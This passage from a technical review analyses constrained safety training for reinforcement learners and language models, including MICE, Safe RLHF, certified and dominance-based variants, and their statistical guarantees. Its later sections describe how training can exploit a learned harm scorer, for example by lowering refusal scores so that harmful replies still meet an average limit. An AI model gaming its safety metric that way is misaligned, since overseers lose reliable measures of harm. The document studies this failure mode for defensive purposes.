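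Checking decisions takes the most effort. Each cost level took 1,800 true evaluations, 1,500 to compare the five shapes and 300 to certify the winner, not counting the first 100 problems, which were used only to measure cost. A simulator can do this overnight, but for an agent that sends emails and payments, people would have to judge 1,800 chosen actions. The agent would also have to choose them with the guard in place, because actions it proposes without the guard are no evidence of how it searches for ones that pass. At a 1% budget, 300 problems would produce only about three violations for each shape, too few to choose reliably among the shapes.

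The certificate also applies only to one mix of problems. Thind and colleagues used five equally common types of objective, so a selected risk of 12% could mean 60% for one type and zero for the others. Two of the types were designed to steer the solver towards points where the model underestimated the constraint, which may make the test harsher than ordinary use. If the mix changes by a total variation distance of d, the selected risk can rise by up to d. Changing the solver, or even its number of starting points, requires a new certificate.

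### Underestimation by safety critics and MICE

In reinforcement learning, the optimiser's curse can bias the critic's estimates, because the critic learns from its own predictions about actions that the policy prefers. Suppose three possible next actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate then averages 8.3. An algorithm that builds its training target from the lowest estimate passes this underestimate back to earlier states, where the algorithm can again select estimates that are too low.

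Gao, Ding and colleagues argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) that a milder form of this also affects algorithms that never take an explicit minimum. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, training moves it towards actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because of errors. They checked two standard algorithms, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method, by comparing the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost during training in the environments tested.

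Their correction, called MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in the memory and computes an extra cost cᴵ, which is higher when the similarity is greater. The critic's target becomes

c + βcᴵ + γQ(s′, a′),

where c is the observed cost, γ is the discount and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate for the next state and action. The algorithm compares the critic's estimates with the costs of recent runs. It raises the weight β when the critic has been too low and reduces it when the critic has been too high. A trust region keeps each new policy close to the one that filled the memory.

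Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds. MICE had fewer violations than the standard methods while earning similar rewards, and its estimation error approached zero. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The algorithm's performance therefore depends on where it adds the cost as well as how much it adds.

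They also prove that the corrected critic converges to the right values, but only for problems small enough to store every value in a table. Convergence requires the extra cost to fade during training, so later safety depends on what the critic has learned by then. The evidence concerns average cost, so it doesn't show that MICE would correct an underestimated CVaR.

The memory can't contain a kind of harm the agent has never encountered. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing records where collecting unsafe experience would be too expensive, as in autonomous driving. Their experiments also assume that every observed cost is accurate. If costs are noisy, they propose storing states by their expected future cost instead. That would reduce the effect of isolated errors in the observed costs. But if the expected costs came from the critic, the memory could miss states whose harm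 the critic underestimates.

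## Harm scores learned from human preferences

In those experiments, a simulator provided the cost of every step. No comparable tool measures how harmful a language model's reply is, so developers ask people to judge replies and train a cost model to predict the judgements. They then train the language model to keep the predicted cost under a limit.

### What comparisons can determine

Most of the judgements are comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, takes the probability that the annotator picks y₁ over y₂ for prompt x to be

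σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where C is the cost score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train the cost model by minimising the average of −log σ(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the reply that the annotator found more harmful.

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so a limit such as "cost at most 0" has no meaning in a model trained on comparisons alone. Annotators also compare replies only within a prompt, so the added constant could differ between prompts. A network that uses the same weights for every prompt is unlikely to learn very different constants, but nothing in the data would correct them if it did.

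This matters even more for CVaR. The constants affect which prompts the worst 5% of replies come from, and CVaR then averages the scores of those replies as if they were amounts of harm. But a gap between two scores measures how reliably annotators agree on which reply is worse. If everyone agrees that an insult is worse than a greeting, and that bomb instructions are worse than an insult, the two gaps may be equally large.

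Suppose the worst 5% of one model's replies all score 5, while half of another model's worst 5% score 2 and half score 7. The second model has the lower 5% CVaR, 4.5 against 5. But if true harm is e raised to the power of the score, the second model's worst replies are more harmful on average, at about 552 against 148. The human comparisons used to learn the scores are compatible with either scale of harm. As with other scores that only rank harms, a chance constraint is safer, though someone still has to choose its cut-off.

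### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) supplied a cut-off by collecting safety labels as well as preferences. Their method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model learned from people's preferences. Crowdworkers first labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

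The cost model's training loss adds a term −log σ(s·C) for each reply, where s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the term as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0.

Zero is a lenient boundary for a harm budget. If the labels alone determined the score C, σ(C) would estimate the probability that annotators call the reply unsafe. A score of 0 would then mean a 50% probability, and a 1% limit would require a score of at most −4.6. The comparisons also affect the score, so this conversion is only approximate.

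Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most 0. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues instead limited the average cost, with an adjustable margin d:

E[C] + d ≤ 0.

Limiting this average protects less against severe harm than the expected-cost limits described earlier, because these scores can be negative. If costs can't fall below zero, an average of 10 implies that at most a tenth of cases cost 100 or more. That bound no longer holds when scores can be negative. If 90% of replies score −5 and 10% score +20, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. A model could even lower the scores of its refusals by making them more emphatic, then give more harmful replies elsewhere and still meet the limit.

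Dai and colleagues enforced the limit with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, which they compared with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. The extreme penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the current model to find new prompts that drew harmful replies. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The result is convincing because people judged the replies. The cost model couldn't have measured a rate that low, because the version trained on data from all three rounds classified only about 86% of replies correctly. It matched the annotators' harm rankings 70% of the time, while the annotators agreed with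 one another on harmlessness only 67% of the time.

Human judgement is expensive, so researchers often use cost models instead. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of preference data, assessed the effect of this kind of training with a fixed cost model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used the same released cost model to train and evaluate its language model, so a harmful reply that the cost model wrongly scores as safe during training also counts as a success in the evaluation.

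### High-confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF doesn't establish whether the finished model meets its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test for this. Their method has three steps:

1. The developers set aside some prompts for testing.
2. They train the language model on the other prompts under a pessimistic limit: the mean cost plus K standard deviations must be at most τ.
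3. They generate replies to the m test prompts, score them, and compute an upper bound on the mean cost. If the bound is at most τ, they accept the model. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

sample mean + t · (sample standard deviation) / √m.

With 4,000 test prompts and a certificate failure probability of 10%, the margin for the final test is about 0.02 standard deviations. The training margin, K, is much wider because an optimiser that checks its limit thousands of times can find a model that passes by luck. K is four times the t-test margin for one training batch plus twice the margin for the final test. For a batch of 128 replies, K is about half a standard deviation, almost 25 times the final test's margin.

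If the sample mean is normally distributed, the method has at most a 10% chance of accepting a model whose true mean harm score is over the limit. Normality is a reasonable approximation for 4,000 replies unless a few extreme scores dominate the average. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a known range for the scores.

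They trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To test the guarantee, they repeated the procedure 30 times with the smallest model, using 1,000 training prompts and a limit of 0. Every candidate passed the final test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Because the final test never rejected a candidate, the experiment is better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test.

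A single trial with Llama 3.2-3B used stricter limits. Safe RLHF and the new method both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's replies less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

The guarantee applies to the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken when users change how they phrase requests or when rare harmful prompts become common.

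A less obvious problem is that the limit has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the safe/unsafe terms, which they describe as artificially inflating and deflating the scores. In Safe RLHF, those terms made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Without them, adding 15 to every score would leave the cost model's training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. The test is statistically sound, but passing it doesn't imply any particular rate of harm.

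### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

One way to handle the lack of a fixed zero point in the harm scores is to compare the new model with a reference model, the model before this stage of training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level z, the new model's cost exceeds z no more often than the reference model's does.

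Dominance amounts to a chance constraint at every cut-off, with the reference model's rates as the budgets. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale or adding the same constant to all scores makes no difference, though adding a different constant for each prompt would. But dominance guarantees only an improvement over the reference model. If the reference model leaks private data in 5% of its replies, a new model that leaks it in 4.9% can dominate it.

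Dominance either holds or doesn't, which makes it hard to optimise, so RAD uses a softer measure. Let Q(q) be the cost level that a share q of replies stays below. The training constraint is

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the weights w(q) average 1. The left side adds up the improvements at all quantiles. To compute it, the algorithm samples replies, scores them and sorts the scores. A smoothed version of the calculation, borrowed from optimal transport, then shows how to adjust the language model.

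The weights connect this constraint to spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles using weights that never decrease towards the worst outcomes. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes, and zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. Other choices raise the weight gradually towards the tail.

However, the constraint counts only the quantiles that improve. Suppose RAD uses the weights for a 10% CVaR, and half of that tail improves by 40 while the other half, which contains the worst replies, gets worse by 60. The measured improvement is 20, which satisfies the constraint if κ is 10, but the CVaR has risen by 10. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the risk measure falls by at least κ minus the total deterioration, so a fall of at least κ is guaranteed only if no quantile gets worse. They say the deterioration typically approaches zero towards the end of training,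 but the constraint doesn't require this.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several sets of weights, using κ = 10 and a 10% tail share for CVaR. For a fair comparison, they set Safe RLHF's limit on average cost to −10, because the reference model's average cost was about 0 and a limit of 0 would have required no improvement.

The table shows two evaluations. In the first, the cost model used in training scored the replies. In the second, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's replies with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

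| Model | Safe replies, by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, by GPT-4o-mini | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

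The cost model classified 3% of the CVaR version's replies as unsafe, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. As expected of a tail constraint, the CVaR version had a lower CVaR but a higher average cost, and the reward model scored its replies as less helpful.

The difference was much smaller under the independent judge. The CVaR version led by less than 4 percentage points on HarmBench, while its results varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs. The exponential and power weights had clearer leads. The prompts changed along with the judge, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the cost model was wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on the 97%. The advantage over Safe RLHF also varied by version. The version with equal weights was no better by either judge, and a version based on VaR averaged only 88% safe replies, with large differences between runs.

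### Other constrained methods

Some methods apply risk measures to something other than harm. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method limits how far the model drifts from its reference model by applying CVaR or a similar measure to the drift at each token (a word or piece of a word). The main tests measured drift, agreement with preference labels and win rates on a general benchmark, but did not use a separate judge of harm. Limiting drift helps a model keep its existing abilities, but it also preserves any tendency the reference model has to give dangerous advice.

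Du and colleagues also build on DPO, but they do limit the expected harm score. Their method first trains a model on the helpfulness comparisons, then uses that model and the harm comparisons to train the final one. This takes less memory than Safe RLHF because it requires two trained models instead of three, but the limit still applies to the average harm score.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace both the cost model and the multiplier. Their cost model is a classifier that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, trained on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe. Instead of using an adjustable multiplier, they subtract a penalty equal to a fixed weight λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit d. They prove that if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the best policy under this penalty has an average cost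 of at most d + ε.

The "certifiable" part is therefore a bound on the average learned cost. The proof also assumes that some policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R, the penalty has to be twice as large. Pandit and colleagues chose the penalty λ by trial and error, without using R. A penalty of 30 kept all the replies they plotted in the region their own cost model scored as safe, but made many of them less helpful.

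They justify the new cost model with an example in which comparisons raise a safe reply's score above zero. Five replies to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The example depends on counting each label once, but Safe RLHF's loss counts the labels of both replies again in every comparison. With that weighting, the safe reply would score −0.45 and still be classified as safe.

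Pandit and colleagues' experimental evidence is stronger. Experts reviewed Safe RLHF's replies to 1,000 prompts and found at least 714 of them safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94. This low acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. The new prompts may partly explain the discrepancy, since many contained alarming words in harmless contexts, and a mismatch in cut-offs could also contribute. When comparing replies for harmlessness, human judges preferred the new method's in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 455. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model, a question Pandit and colleagues leave to future work.

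*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against learned cost while the language model generates its reply, without retraining the model. Any error in the cost scores still affects which replies users get.

### What a tail limit adds

The clearest benefit of a tail limit is that it stops harmless replies from compensating for harmful ones. In the earlier example, where 90% of replies scored −5 and 10% scored +20, the 10% CVaR is 20, and it stays at 20 even if more emphatic refusals lower the other scores. This works even when the scores are inaccurate, as long as they rank the harmful replies highest.

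A CVaR limit also depends on how high the top scores are, which comparisons determine poorly. If a severe reply scores 5 points above a mild one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will call the mild one worse about once in 150 comparisons. If the gap is 10 points, the rate falls to about once in 22,000. After 100 comparisons in which annotators always call the severe reply worse, either gap is plausible, but the larger could give almost twice the CVaR. The network's score for such a reply is mostly extrapolation.

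RAD's experiments mostly avoided this problem by using a 10% tail share. The cost model classed 97% of the CVaR version's replies as safe, so about seven-tenths of the "worst" replies were among them. Annotators label plenty of replies near the boundary between safe and unsafe. With a tail share of 0.1%, the tail average would depend almost entirely on kinds of replies that annotators had rarely seen. For harms that rare, limiting the share of replies above a labelled cut-off seems wiser than limiting their average score, because the share doesn't depend on how far the extrapolated scores exceed the cut-off.

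### Evidence that training exploits the cost model

Training against a cost model favours replies whose harm the model underestimates, a problem that arises whenever an estimate is optimised. Both papers by Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect in reward models, where scores kept rising while the replies got worse. The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence of the effect in cost models.

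The most informative numbers come from Pandit and colleagues, because experts checked replies that each cost model had accepted.

| Cost model | Replies from | Accepted | Unsafe, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | the model trained against it | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | the model trained against it | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
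| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

If a language model had learned to exploit its cost model, the replies that cost model accepts should be unsafe more often than those from a language model trained against a different cost model. The results for the Safe RLHF cost model fit that pattern, but they are based on only 8 and 13 unsafe replies. The results for the newer cost model show the opposite. The simplest explanation for both results is that Certifiable Safe RLHF produces safer replies in general, which could hide a moderate amount of exploitation.

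In all four cases, more than 5% of the accepted replies were unsafe, so none of these combinations would meet a 1% harm budget on such prompts, whether or not exploitation is the cause.

Stronger optimisation could make the errors worse. Pandit and colleagues also describe drawing several replies to a prompt (they used ten) and returning the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Drawing more replies never hurts if the scores are perfect, but their bound on the error from imperfect scores grows with the number of draws, so beyond some point more draws may do harm.

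A direct test would be to have people label random samples of a language model's replies from successive stages of training. If the learned cost keeps falling while the share of harmful replies stops falling or rises, the model is exploiting its cost model. The samples must be random because labelling only the replies with the highest learned cost would miss any harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe.
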